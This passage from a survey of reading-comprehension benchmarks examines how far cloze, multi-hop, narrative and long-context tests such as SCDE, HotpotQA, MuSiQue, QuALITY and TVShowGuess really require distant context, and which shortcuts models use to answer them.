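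With one sentence, the model did nearly as well as people. Xie and colleagues conclude that it could not use long-term context, but their comparison is uneven because people got the whole passage, while the model got three sentences and had been trained on isolated ones. The model's mistakes are more informative. In one item, Nancy opens the door, finds nobody there and thinks, "I am the ___ to arrive." The model did not choose "first", even though it was given the sentence about the empty office. As in the camera example, the clue is in an adjacent sentence, so the item requires a second sentence but not distant context.

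Teachers' blanks also seem to require different skills from random ones, because training on one kind transferred poorly to the other. A network trained on random blanks got 38.1% of the teachers' blanks right, ten points less than one trained on teachers' blanks, and a network trained on teachers' blanks got only 42.2% of the random ones right.

### Removing whole sentences

When only a word is missing, the rest of its sentence gives clues to it. *SCDE* (Kong, Gangal and Hovy, 2020) uses exam exercises in which whole sentences are missing. A typical passage has about 320 words, five blanks and seven candidate sentences, two of which don't fit any blank.

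In one passage advising students who plan to study abroad, a blank follows a sentence telling them that they will go "as a student", not a tourist. One candidate answer suggests reading up on the country's history and culture, and another says that following local trends will make it less obvious that you are a foreigner. Either could follow the previous sentence, and only the rest of the passage, which is about learning how the country works, favours the first. Another blank in the same passage is much easier because its answer and the next sentence both mention finding an apartment.

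Kong and colleagues sorted 500 blanks by hand. They judged that 42% needed an inference and 20% needed a summary of several sentences. For the rest, it was enough to match shared words (18%) or recognize a paraphrase (19%). People filled 87.1% of the blanks correctly, and the best system, a version of BERT trained on these exercises, filled 71.7%. The system came close to people on blanks that needed only shared words or a paraphrase, but fell well behind on those that needed inference or summary. In a passage about enjoying life as a teenager, it chose a sentence containing "enjoy" and "life" over the correct one, "Learn to appreciate small things", which sums up the examples that follow.

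The shared list guards against the problem that spoiled the Story Cloze Test. Most wrong candidates for one blank are right answers to another, so a system can't reject them by their style. The two true distractors could still have been recognisable on their own, so Kong and colleagues trained BERT to spot them without the passage. It scored 38% F1, while calling every candidate a distractor would score about 42%, so the classifier had found nothing useful.

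They also tested whether the teachers' distractors made the exercise harder. Replacing these with random sentences from other passages raised BERT's accuracy from 71.7% to 77.9%. Removing the distractors raised it to 80.9%, though part of that gain comes from having fewer options to choose from.

The evidence that SCDE needs distant context is weaker. BERT scored 47.2% when it saw only the sentence before each blank, 66.5% with the sentences on both sides, and 71.7% with all the sentences. Kong and colleagues infer that the task needs "discourse-level context", but the two neighbouring sentences account for about nine tenths of BERT's margin over guessing. BERT may have been bad at using the more distant sentences, particularly as the researchers cut long inputs to 256 tokens. The paper doesn't include a test of people given only the neighbouring sentences, which would have settled the question.

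Sharing a list of candidates between blanks also allows a shortcut, elimination. BERT got 66.6% when it filled the blanks from left to right and 71.7% when it scored all the possible arrangements and chose the best. The second method lets a confident answer for one blank rule out a candidate for another. A pupil can also use elimination to fill a blank without understanding the text around it.

### What the items cost

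LAMBADA's filter cost $1.24 for each item that survived, or about $12,400 in total. At that price, a set of 1.8 million passages, the number Chu and colleagues' program collected, would have cost more than $2 million. Paperno and colleagues would have liked more readers at the first step and might have accepted synonyms as answers, but they could not afford the extra judgments.

Exam questions seem to take less work because teachers have already written them, but the supply is limited. Xie and colleagues downloaded 332,755 questions and kept 99,433 after removing duplicates, questions that relied on pictures, and questions whose answers they could not read reliably. Kong and colleagues kept 29,731 of 68,515 blanks. Automatic deletion has no such limit, and BookTest, which was built that way, has 14.1 million training items.

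Researchers can manage with fewer teacher-written exercises if they reserve them for testing and train mostly on automatically generated ones. Kong and colleagues generated exercises by removing random sentences from 16,706 other exam passages. BERT scored 65.2% on the teachers' exercises after training only on the generated ones and 74.5% after training on both kinds. For CLOTH, Xie and colleagues added automatically generated blanks to the training data and gave more weight to words that a teacher would be likely to delete. Their system was 58.3% accurate on the teachers' blanks, compared with 48.4% for a network trained only on teachers' blanks.

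## Questions meant to combine two or more passages

When one sentence isn't enough to fill a blank in LAMBADA or SCDE, the missing clue is elsewhere in the same short passage. Other benchmarks put the necessary facts in separate documents. In a *multi-hop question*, the reader needs the answer to a first question to be able to ask the second.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) discuss a question about the former name of the animal whose habitat a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. A reader can learn from one Wikipedia paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from a second that people used to call it the "pygmy chimpanzee". The bonobo is the *bridge* between the two paragraphs.

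### How HotpotQA's makers collected the questions

The bonobo question comes from *HotpotQA* (2018), a benchmark of 112,779 questions by Yang, Qi and colleagues. They paired Wikipedia articles when the opening paragraph of one linked to the other, since a link usually means the subjects are related. Crowd workers read both opening paragraphs and wrote a question that required both. Other workers got two similar subjects, such as two basketball players, and wrote a question comparing them.

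A search program then picked eight more paragraphs, called distractors, that shared words with the question. A system receives all ten paragraphs in random order. The question writers never saw the distractors, so they could not check whether answering the question still required both of their own paragraphs once the other eight were added.

Yang and colleagues tried to keep easy questions out of the test. When someone wrote mostly questions that could be answered from one paragraph, they moved that person's questions into the training data. They also moved every question that their own neural network answered correctly and confidently. From a sample of 100 of the remaining questions, they estimated that 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs. People scored 91.4% F1, and the network scored 59.0%.

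### The only animal in ten paragraphs

Only one of the ten paragraphs for the bonobo question is about an animal. A system that looks for an animal's former name can copy "pygmy chimpanzee" from that paragraph without identifying what the reserve protects. This applies the type-and-overlap rule from SQuAD to ten paragraphs instead of one.

To measure how often this works, Min and colleagues built a system that cannot combine paragraphs. It runs BERT on the question and one paragraph at a time, each time producing an answer and an estimate of the probability that the paragraph contains no answer. The system returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. It scored 67.1% F1, while the best published system at the time scored 69.8%.

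People could skip the first step too. The researchers took 200 bridge questions and hid the paragraph needed for that step, which does not contain the answer. In the bonobo example, this is the paragraph about the reserve. Graduate students scored 82.1% F1 with the remaining nine paragraphs, and a different group scored 87.4% with all ten. The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand.

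| What the question requires | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught; the paragraphs mention several universities | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | The government post of the woman who played a film role; only one actress in the paragraphs held such a post | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, whom the question also describes as a famous shipbuilder | 26% |
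| One paragraph, with no second step at all | The release date of an album | 8% |
| Unclear, because the official answer is wrong or ambiguous | | 4% |

Better distractors could repair the second group but not the third and fourth, which together make up 34% of the sample. That is far more than the 6% that Yang and colleagues estimated, probably because the two teams applied different standards. A careful reader would want to confirm that the founder of Kaiser Ventures was the shipbuilder, but a system can answer correctly without doing so. Because the sample has only 100 questions, the share that needs both paragraphs could be anywhere from about 19% to 36%.

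Comparison questions are harder to answer with a shortcut. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) reports that they make up 21% of the development set. On those that clearly need two facts, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the single-paragraph system scored only 54.5%, when guessing between the two names would earn about 50%.

### One sentence at a time, and no text at all

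Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, split the text more finely, using models that score each sentence separately against the question and pick the one most likely to contain the answer. One HotpotQA question asks which city is home to the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. A system is meant to connect the family to the Oberoi Group, and then the group to Delhi. But the sentence with the answer, "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", repeats so much of the question that a system can find it without making the first connection.

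| Benchmark | Random sentence contains the answer | Best sentence-by-sentence model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiHop | 6.5% | 66.1% |
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 57.2% |
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 88.0% |

These figures are upper estimates of how many questions can be answered from one sentence, because finding the right sentence is easier than answering the question. Some sentences contain several plausible answers, and choosing between them requires information from another sentence.

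WikiHop, the Wikipedia part of QAngaroo, had a worse problem, which was that many of its questions could be answered without the documents. QAngaroo's questions are database entries with a blank, and each WikiHop item comes with a list of candidates, about ten on average according to *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains* (2019), so guessing would get roughly 10% right. A model that saw only the question and the candidates got 59.7%. Three published systems that used the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. In one item, the blank is a man's employer, and only one candidate, a university, is an organisation.

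Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine names from the paragraphs to each correct answer. A model without the paragraphs scored 68.0%, and a network that had them scored 70.0%. This is weak evidence against HotpotQA itself, because they drew the nine names at random and many must have been the wrong type. But the same network scored 76.0% when it learned to copy answers from the text and chose from the list only when tested. Training with the list had apparently given it an easier pattern to learn than reading the paragraphs.

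### Adding a paragraph that breaks the shortcut

Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions and tested whether models were using it. One question asks where the former employer of Sachin Warrier, a singer who used to be a software engineer, has its headquarters. He worked for Tata Consultancy Services, which is headquartered in Mumbai. None of the distractor passages mentions a headquarters, so a system can find the answer by looking for that word, without identifying Warrier's employer.

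Their program copies the paragraph about the company and replaces the answer with a similar word, so Mumbai becomes Delhi. It also replaces the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, in this case about a racing circuit in Valencia. The new paragraph describes an IT company called "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" with headquarters in Delhi. Warrier never worked there, so the answer is still Mumbai, but a search for a headquarters now finds two cities. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the altered items and found none in which the new text contradicted the right answer.

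When four such paragraphs replaced ordinary distractors, a strong network's exact-match score fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. In 96.3% of the new errors, its answer included text from an added paragraph. A network that had connected Warrier to Tata would have had no reason to choose Delhi, so these errors are good evidence that the network often skipped the first step. Training on altered items raised its score on them to 37.7%. A network designed to work in two steps scored 34.7% on them without that training and 40.7% with it.

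Min and colleagues had less success with harder distractors. They searched Wikipedia for 50 paragraphs per question and kept the eight that their single-paragraph system ranked highest. The system's score fell from 67.1% to 46.8%, but retraining on such distractors raised it to 60.1%. The retrained system still could not combine paragraphs, so it must have identified the right one in some other way. Using many more ordinary distractors did not defeat the system either. It still scored 53.1% when given 500 paragraphs from a search plus the two that the question writer had used.

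### A test for disconnected reasoning

The single-paragraph system shows that a shortcut exists, but not how much another model depends on it. To measure this, *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test that works on any model. The paper defines *disconnected reasoning* as getting the answer by combining what was found in separate parts of the evidence, without using one part to interpret the other.

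Their example asks which country became independent when the cold war started. One fact gives the start of the cold war as 1947, and another gives 1947 as the year of India's independence. The test has four steps:

1. Remove the fact about India, ask the question, and record the model's answer *a*₁ and its confidence *s*(*a*₁).
2. Put that fact back, remove the one about the cold war, and record *a*₂ and *s*(*a*₂).
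3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence.
4. If that answer is correct, count the item as solvable by disconnected reasoning, since the model never saw both facts together.

If India is the only country in the text with a date of independence, the model will probably answer "India" in step 2 even without the date the cold war began. With *n* supporting facts, there are 2^(*n*−1) − 1 ways to divide them into two groups (three ways for three facts, seven for four), and the item counts if any division produces the right answer.

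XLNet, a strong language model of the time, scored 71.9% F1 on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues found that disconnected reasoning, or answering without connecting the facts, could account for all but 17.5 points of this score. It could also account for all but about 17.5 points of the score of a much simpler and older network, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over that network was in disconnected reasoning.

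They present these figures as a measure of how much models do cheat, which is a slight overstatement. A model that can answer from half the evidence may still connect both halves when it has them, as Srikanth and Rudinger found with sentence pairs. The 17.5 points are better understood as the part of the score that is evidence that the model connects facts. The model could have earned the other 54.4 points either by connecting facts or by using only half the evidence.

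Trivedi and colleagues also used incomplete evidence to make the benchmark stricter. For each question, they added two versions with one supporting fact missing. The model has to identify these as unanswerable, and it gets no credit unless it judges all three versions correctly. A model that never used the missing fact won't detect its absence. The stricter test reduced the score available through disconnected reasoning from 59.8% to 40.7%.

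### Building questions from single steps

The same researchers also wanted to block the shortcut and vary the number of steps, which is easier when the questions are built with those aims in mind. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) explain the goal with a calculation. Suppose a model performs each step correctly with probability *p*, and can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*. If the steps are independent, a model that works through all *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*k*, while one that skips to the last step succeeds with probability *r*, however long the chain. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, working through them all succeeds 66% of the time, so skipping is the better strategy if *r* is 0.7. A good benchmark therefore needs *r* to be smaller than *p*^*k*.

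They started with one-step questions from five existing collections, including SQuAD, and built the new benchmark as follows:

1. Find two questions where the answer to the first appears in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, which leads to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
2. Blank out the linking name and give a trained model "Who succeeded ___?" with the right paragraph and nine others. Discard the pair if the model can still find the answer.
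3. Discard the pair if a model can answer the first question without any text.
4. Join the surviving pairs into chains of two to four steps, and have people write each chain as one question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
5. Add near-miss paragraphs until there are 20. A program searches for them using the one-step questions with the linking names removed, so it tends to find other people who succeeded someone. It searches only paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection, so the right paragraphs don't stand out by their style.

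Only 26.5% of the second questions passed the check in step 2. The researchers also kept any one-step question, answer or supporting paragraph from appearing in both the training and test data. The final dataset has 24,814 questions.

The table compares MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki), which combines facts using hand-written rules. All figures are F1 scores, and the models had equal amounts of training data.

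| | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| One paragraph only | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The best model scored 49.8% on MuSiQue, 28 points below people. Trivedi and colleagues put the gap at three times that of the earlier benchmarks. But a test can be hard without requiring several passages, so it's more useful to compare a model that reads everything with one that reads a single paragraph. Without the checks in steps 2 and 3, the two scored 60.6% and 59.2%. With both checks, they scored 42.3% and 32.0%, so the gain from reading the other nineteen paragraphs rose from about one point to about ten.

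Even so, the single-paragraph model kept three quarters of the full model's score, which means many MuSiQue questions still have a shortcut. The scores by number of steps also suggest this. The best model, which broke each question into steps and answered them in turn, scored 57.9% on two-step questions, 47.9% on three-step ones and 28.1% on four-step ones. If the two-step score is *p*², where *p* is the chance of getting one step right, then *p* is about 0.76. The predicted scores for three and four steps are then 44% and 34%, fairly close to the real ones. The model that read everything at once scored about 42% whatever the number of steps, as we would expect from a model that skips to the last step.

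### What current models already know

Newer language models can often answer these questions without being given any of the passages. *LastingBench* (2025) reports exact-match scores as high as 41% on HotpotQA and 35% on 2Wiki for models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. *Operadic consistency* (2026) reports 15% to 38% for several models on two-step HotpotQA questions.

In *GRASP*, Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning set to the minimum, on 1,000 questions from each benchmark. Their system, also called GRASP, breaks a question into steps and runs a search for each one. The scores are F1.

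| Gemini 3 Flash with | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paragraphs | 53.2 | 49.0 | 29.1 |
| Paragraphs from one search | 70.2 | 42.0 | 46.6 |
| GRASP | 77.2 | 82.5 | 65.1 |

On HotpotQA, the model scored almost as well from memory as Yang and colleagues' network did in 2018 when given the paragraphs. On 2Wiki, a single search lowered the model's score. Jenkins and colleagues describe HotpotQA as increasingly "near-solved" and attribute this to both the shortcuts and memorised answers. GRASP's large gains on the other two benchmarks are better evidence that a system is using the text, because the underlying model is the same in every row.

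MuSiQue is harder to answer through shortcuts, partly because its makers discarded first steps that a model could answer without text. But they used models from 2021, and newer ones can answer more without text. Kim, Park and Han (2026) found in *Hi-Q* that GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the right answer to 13.1% of MuSiQue questions without any text, and GPT-5 to 25.0%. GPT-5 also often supplied the bridge itself when no search had found it. In the bonobo example, a model that did this could name the animal the reserve protects without the first paragraph and would need only the second.

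A model that does this has connected two facts but read only one of them. The test for disconnected reasoning would count this as cheating, a problem that Trivedi and colleagues anticipated in 2020. Removing a paragraph no longer distinguishes a model that skips a step from one that remembers it. Filtering out questions that models can answer without the text, as *RECON* did, doesn't solve this, because a model may know the bridging fact but not the final answer. *RECON*'s filter also let models decline to answer when unsure and counted that as a failure, so questions they could have guessed may have stayed in.

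One way to check for reliance on memory is to require evidence for every step. Kim and colleagues did this on 634 MuSiQue questions. Their system, which used GPT-4o-mini, had to base each answer on the documents that the benchmark lists as support. Its accuracy was 47.6% with this rule and 47.5% without it, so the system was probably not relying much on memory. They did not report the same check for GPT-5.

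Added text is still a useful test for skipped steps, because knowing the right answer can't explain why a model copies a wrong one from a false trail. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) describes false trails that look right except for minor details, and reports that they affected a range of language models, including GPT-4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's large losses on MuSiQue in Lee and colleagues' study may have a similar cause. A right answer despite a false trail is weaker evidence that a model followed the correct steps, since it could have remembered the answer.

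Jenkins and colleagues also read 50 of GRASP's wrong answers on MuSiQue. In only 8 cases, searches had failed to find the necessary text. In 13, the system had planned the wrong steps, almost always on questions that needed three or four steps. In 23, it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, sometimes because the model relied on its prior knowledge instead of the text. The other 6 came from errors in the benchmark, where questions treated two different things with the same name as one, such as Atlanta in Georgia and Atlanta in Michigan, and the system was marked wrong because it distinguished between them.

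## Questions about whole stories and television series

A MuSiQue question joins at most four facts, each stated in a paragraph. In a novel or television series, knowledge of a character builds up over many scenes and may never be stated. A reader might have to infer a motive from actions several chapters apart. Benchmark designers therefore turned to full narratives, hoping that no single snippet would be enough to answer a question. Fiction also helps because its people and events are invented, so a reader new to the story has to learn about them from the text.

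### Few narrative tests are global

The survey by Sang and colleagues that criticised cloze tests on short snippets also classifies tests of narrative understanding along two dimensions. The first is whether a test needs local or global information, a distinction taken from Kintsch's theory. The second is whether the test is about events, characters, the setting or functional structure, which means the role a passage plays in the story.

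| | Events | Characters | Setting | Functional structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | NarrativeQA, questions about a whole book or film | TVShowGuess, naming the speakers in a television script | None | Summarising a screenplay |
| Local | Deciding how two events in a passage are related | Matching a description to a name in a plot summary | Recognising place names | Finding a film's turning points |

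The survey found only a few tests that need global information. None of them covers global setting, such as the historical background of a whole novel. One reason is that someone has to read and understand a long story before writing a good question about it, so most test makers have used short stories or single scenes.

These placements are the survey's judgements rather than measurements, and they aren't always consistent. The survey puts NarrativeQA in the global row, but its discussion suggests that only a small portion of the benchmark's questions are about events spanning several paragraphs. To find out how global a test is, we have to look at what its makers did to check.

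### NarrativeQA and the detour through summaries

Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, collected 46,765 questions about roughly 1,570 books and film scripts averaging about 60,000 tokens each. Crowd workers wrote the questions from Wikipedia summaries of about 650 tokens, without seeing the full texts. They wrote as if to test students who had read the story but not the summary.

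NarrativeQA avoids a problem with SQuAD, whose workers borrowed words from the sentence that held the answer. NarrativeQA's workers could borrow only from a summary, whose author had already condensed and reworded the story. The website also blocked copying. As a result, 44% of the answers appear word for word in the summary but only 30% in the story.

Since the answers are free text, a program compares each one with a reference answer. The main measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both answers contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision and recall then work as they do for F1. One question asks which fatal injury leads to Jacob's death in the film *Jacob's Ladder*, and the reference answer is "A bayonete [sic] stabbing to his gut". If precision and recall count equally, the correct answer "a bayonet wound to the stomach" scores only 0.33, because the only words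 it shares with the reference are "a" and "to", while the wrong answer "a bullet to his gut" scores 0.73.

This lowers people's scores too. When Kočiský and colleagues scored one worker's answers against another's, the result was only 57.0 out of 100. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the test set.

| | Reading the summary | Reading the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Network without any text | 13.2 | 13.2 |
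| Attention Sum Reader | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Network that copies a run of words | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Best run of words, chosen with the answer in view | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| People | 57.0 | not tested |

The copying network's score dropped sharply when it had to use the story, so rewording removed a shortcut that works on summaries. But the drop is weak evidence that the questions need distant parts of the story. The networks could not process 60,000 tokens, so a search program first selected 200-token chunks that resembled the question. If a single paragraph held the answer in different words, the search could miss it, and the score would fall just as far.

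Kočiský and colleagues examined the questions on three films by hand. They report that most questions require at least several paragraphs of the story and that some require segments from different parts of it, but they give no counts. Two of the three examples they print as representative look answerable from a short passage. One asks how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*, which can be answered from a short exchange in which a man makes faces at the baby and compliments Dana on her kid. The other asks in what year a man woke from a long sleep, and one paragraph contains the year.

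The question about Jacob is given as an example of a long-range question because the stabbing comes early in the script and a doctor gives up on him at the end. But the question already includes the fact that the injury is fatal, so a system that found the stabbing could answer without reading the ending. Some HotpotQA questions have a similar flaw, in that they can be answered with only one of their two steps.

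*Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorted 1,000 of the questions by subject. About 75% concerned events, including 41% about relations between events, such as why a character is angry. Only 2.9% asked about the book as a whole, such as where most of the story takes place. A question's subject doesn't determine how far apart the relevant passages are, though, since a story can give an event and its cause in the same paragraph.

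Their best system scored 29.2, while a model given only the question scored 16.8. When the search program was given the correct answer as well as the question, the score rose to 39.3, although the system still read only about ten chunks of each book. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right text. Mou and colleagues did not test whether the system had to combine the ten chunks or whether one was enough.

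Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the low scores. Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, found that 8 of the 177 books in the test set had the wrong summary. They removed those books, along with plays and texts that weren't stories, and had a language model correct the remaining questions and answers, 38% of which it changed. That figure overstates the errors, because many of the changes only reworded items that human checkers considered acceptable.

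Bonomo and colleagues also compared how closely different scoring methods matched human judges' rankings of systems. Measures based on shared words, including ROUGE-L, matched them poorly. Language models used as judges agreed strongly with people, even when the models were small. An earlier study had found more favorable results for word overlap, but it tested older systems that copied their wording from the text, and it used summaries instead of full books.

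### QuALITY and the 45-second reader

The makers of QuALITY paid for the reading that NarrativeQA had avoided. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, used shorter texts, about 5,000 tokens on average and mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles. They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. A hired writer, usually with a background in literature or teaching, read the whole text and wrote ten questions with four options each. The instructions asked for questions that draw on several parts of the text.
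2. Five other people tried each question against the clock. They saw the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to answer.
3. Three to five people read the whole text without a time limit and answered. They also marked whether the question had one clear answer and how much of the text it needed.
4. The researchers kept a question if most of the people agreed on an answer and found the question clear. If most of the hurried readers had got it wrong, it went into the hard subset, and its writer earned a bonus.

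This produced 6,737 questions at a cost of $9.10 each, and 3,360 of them are hard. The table gives the original accuracies. The human figures are based on majority votes of three new readers on a sample of 367 questions.

| | All questions | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5% | 89.1% |
| Best model, with excerpts | 55.4% | 46.7% |
| Best model, without the text | 43.3% | 38.2% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

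The best models read about 300 words of each text, in sentences that a program had picked for their similarity to the question. Models that could process most or all of the text did worse, scoring 39.5% or below. A model that saw no text scored 43.3%, so the low scores of 2021 reflect poor reading as much as hard questions.

The time limit is good evidence that a keyword search is not enough. But a hurried reader can miss an answer for reasons unrelated to distance. The answer may be in one sentence that shares no words with the question, or may require a subtle inference from one paragraph. Five readers are also a small panel. Even if 60% of hurried readers could answer a question, there would be about a one-in-three chance that a majority of the five would get it wrong and the question would count as hard.

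The untimed readers' ratings suggest that the hard questions require only slightly more context than the easy ones. Readers judged that a third or more of the text was needed in 26.1% of ratings for hard questions, compared with 21.7% for easy ones. In 18.7% of ratings for hard questions, they judged that a sentence or two was enough. The readers agreed very little about how much context was needed, so the ratings are a rough guide at best.

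Pang and colleagues also tried picking the 300 words by similarity to the correct answer instead of the question. The best model's accuracy rose to 78.3%, still 15 points below human accuracy, and they conclude that the questions require reasoning over the full passage. That doesn't follow, because the model may have misread excerpts that a person would have found sufficient. The 78.3% also doesn't show that 300 words are usually enough, because choosing text that resembles the correct answer reveals that answer. Testing people on only the excerpts would have been more informative.

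*L-Eval* (2023), a collection of long-text tests, reviewed 202 of the questions and found that extracting paragraphs was enough to solve most of them. It added questions that require the whole story, such as how many words the story contains and who speaks the longest line of dialogue. These questions are global but shallow, because a system has to process every page to answer them but doesn't have to understand any of the story.

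### TVShowGuess and the missing speakers

Some of the survey's authors built *TVSHOWGUESS* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) to test the global character cell of the grid. *TVSHOWGUESS* uses scripts from five American series, including *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, and replaces the main characters' names with labels such as P0 and P1. The system gets a scene, a list of the main characters in it and all the earlier scenes with their names intact, and has to work out which character each label stands for.

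TVShowGuess resembles a cloze test, since the tester removes names and the reader restores them from a list. But unlike the shuffled markers in the CNN items, these names belong to characters with histories. In one *Friends* scene, a speaker reassures Rachel about drinking coffee by saying "I went thru this with Ben and Carol." The scene doesn't explain who Ben and Carol are, but a viewer of the show knows that they are Ross's son and former wife, so the speaker must be Ross.

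Other examples are less convincing. In a scene from *The Big Bang Theory* with only Leonard and Penny, one of them says that "the guys and I" are thinking of investing in a comic book store. The researchers explain that Leonard and his friends discussed this in an earlier scene. But the phrase alone makes Leonard the more likely speaker, even to a reader who has never seen the show.

To measure how often earlier episodes matter, two researchers went through 105 scenes from these two series and recorded what evidence identified each speaker.

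| Evidence | *Friends* | *The Big Bang Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier events | 36.4% | 27.2% |
| Facts, such as a job or a relationship | 20.5% | 33.1% |
| Personality | 7.3% | 21.9% |
| Way of speaking | 0.7% | 9.9% |
| Background or other clues in the scene | 33.1% | 12.6% |
| Someone says the name | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Elimination of the other candidates | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| **Needs earlier scenes, directly or indirectly** | **46.4%** | **67.5%** |

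Identifying a speaker could require several kinds of evidence, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Sang and colleagues write in their introduction that over 60% of cases depend on the characters' history, but the average for the two series is 57%. They counted a case as independent of history whenever clues in the scene were enough, which makes the estimate conservative. However, they call the labelling of indirect cases, such as recognising someone by personality, very subjective.

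Even so, this is better evidence than NarrativeQA or QuALITY provided, because it records, for each speaker, what a person would need to know. But Sang and colleagues did not run an experiment like the last-sentence test for LAMBADA, which here would mean showing single scenes to people who had never watched the series.

None of their models used the earlier scenes when answering, so they come close to being such an experiment, and the results raise doubts about the design. These are accuracies on the development data, and the human figures come from one person who had not watched the seasons in question.

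| | *Friends* | *The Big Bang Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| Model that sees only the speaker's own lines | 67.8% | 61.6% |
| Best model that sees the scene | 77.0% | 63.9% |
| Person | 98.7% | 89.8% |

The person scored 22 to 26 points higher than the best models of 2022, and most of the person's few mistakes were on speakers that nobody could have identified from the script. But a model that saw only a character's own lines still did far better than guessing. Most models were about 20 points less accurate on speakers whose identification depended on earlier scenes. On *Friends*, this would mean that the best model identified roughly two thirds of those speakers correctly, although it was given no earlier scenes.

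However, the models had trained on thousands of scenes with the names attached, so they had some knowledge of the characters. They could learn which topics and phrases go with Sheldon, for example, without remembering anything that happened to him. This is a kind of global information, since it comes from the whole series, but it is much cruder than an understanding of the plot. The annotators' categories also partly hid this shortcut, because people seldom reported relying on a character's way of speaking.

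Sang and colleagues separately tested whether a strong text-similarity model could retrieve relevant past events. For each scene where the speaker's identity depended on a memory, the model chose three of the 20 preceding scenes. The researchers had chosen 20 so that at least one scene would always contain the relevant event. The model's three choices included such a scene in only 35.5% of cases.

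How bad that result is depends on how many of the 20 scenes were relevant. With one relevant scene, a random choice of three would include it 15% of the time. With three relevant scenes, a random choice would include at least one about 40% of the time, so the model would have done no better than chance. Either way, the contrast with SQuAD is large. Counting shared words was usually enough to find the right sentence in SQuAD, but a scene about investing in a shop may not resemble the scene that explains who is speaking.

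The window also limits how far back the evidence can be. Twenty scenes of *Friends* come to about 17,000 tokens, far more than a LAMBADA passage but a small part of the over 2,800 *Friends* scenes in the dataset. The scripts come from a public fan website, so a current language model may have trained on them and could name the speakers from memory.

### What narrative tests still leave out

In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) listed 50 tasks that make up narrative understanding and checked which ones existing benchmarks cover. The tasks fall into four areas: what happens in the story, who tells it and in what style, the order and pace in which the text reveals it, and its context, such as its genre or purpose. Of the 78 benchmarks they found, 39 had no usable public data. Ten of the other 39 matched the list on all three points they compared: how much text a judgement covers,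 what form the answer takes, and how far readers may reasonably disagree.

They estimate that existing benchmarks cover about 27% of the tasks on the list. This figure doesn't measure how much of narrative understanding researchers can test, because nobody has established how important each task is, and the estimate excludes benchmarks without public data.

Nineteen benchmarks dealt with the content of the story, five with order and pace, and two with narration. None tested style, which includes allusion and figurative language, and almost none tested revelation, meaning how a text creates suspense, curiosity and surprise. Questions written from a plot summary are unlikely to test revelation, because a summary openly states information that is withheld from readers of the full story.

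Hamilton and colleagues also list events among the neglected subjects, while Sang and colleagues' survey found more tests of events than of anything else. The findings differ because Hamilton and colleagues excluded the many collections of stories with labelled events, on the grounds that nobody had packaged them for testing language models.

All but two of the benchmarks examined assume that each question has one right answer. Two careful readers can disagree about why a character leaves home or what a story is for, and both can have support in the text. QuALITY excludes any question that most readers found ambiguous, which makes its scores more trustworthy but also removes questions whose answers depend on how a reader interprets the story as a whole.

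## Long-context tests of current language models

The best systems on NarrativeQA and QuALITY read only excerpts that a search program had picked, because they could not process a whole story well. By 2024, some language models accepted a million tokens in one input, several times the length of an ordinary novel. A tester can now give such a model an entire book and ask about any part of it or all of it.

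A question about a book may still need only one sentence of it, just as most SQuAD questions need only one sentence of a paragraph. The main difficulty is then *retrieval*, or finding the relevant part of a text.

### Finding a needle in a haystack

The best-known long-context test, needle-in-a-haystack, is designed to measure retrieval. The tester inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. For example, the tester might insert "The caretaker hides the spare key under the blue flowerpot" into a novel about whaling and ask where the caretaker hides the spare key. The tester varies the length of the text and the position of the needle to see when the model starts to miss it.

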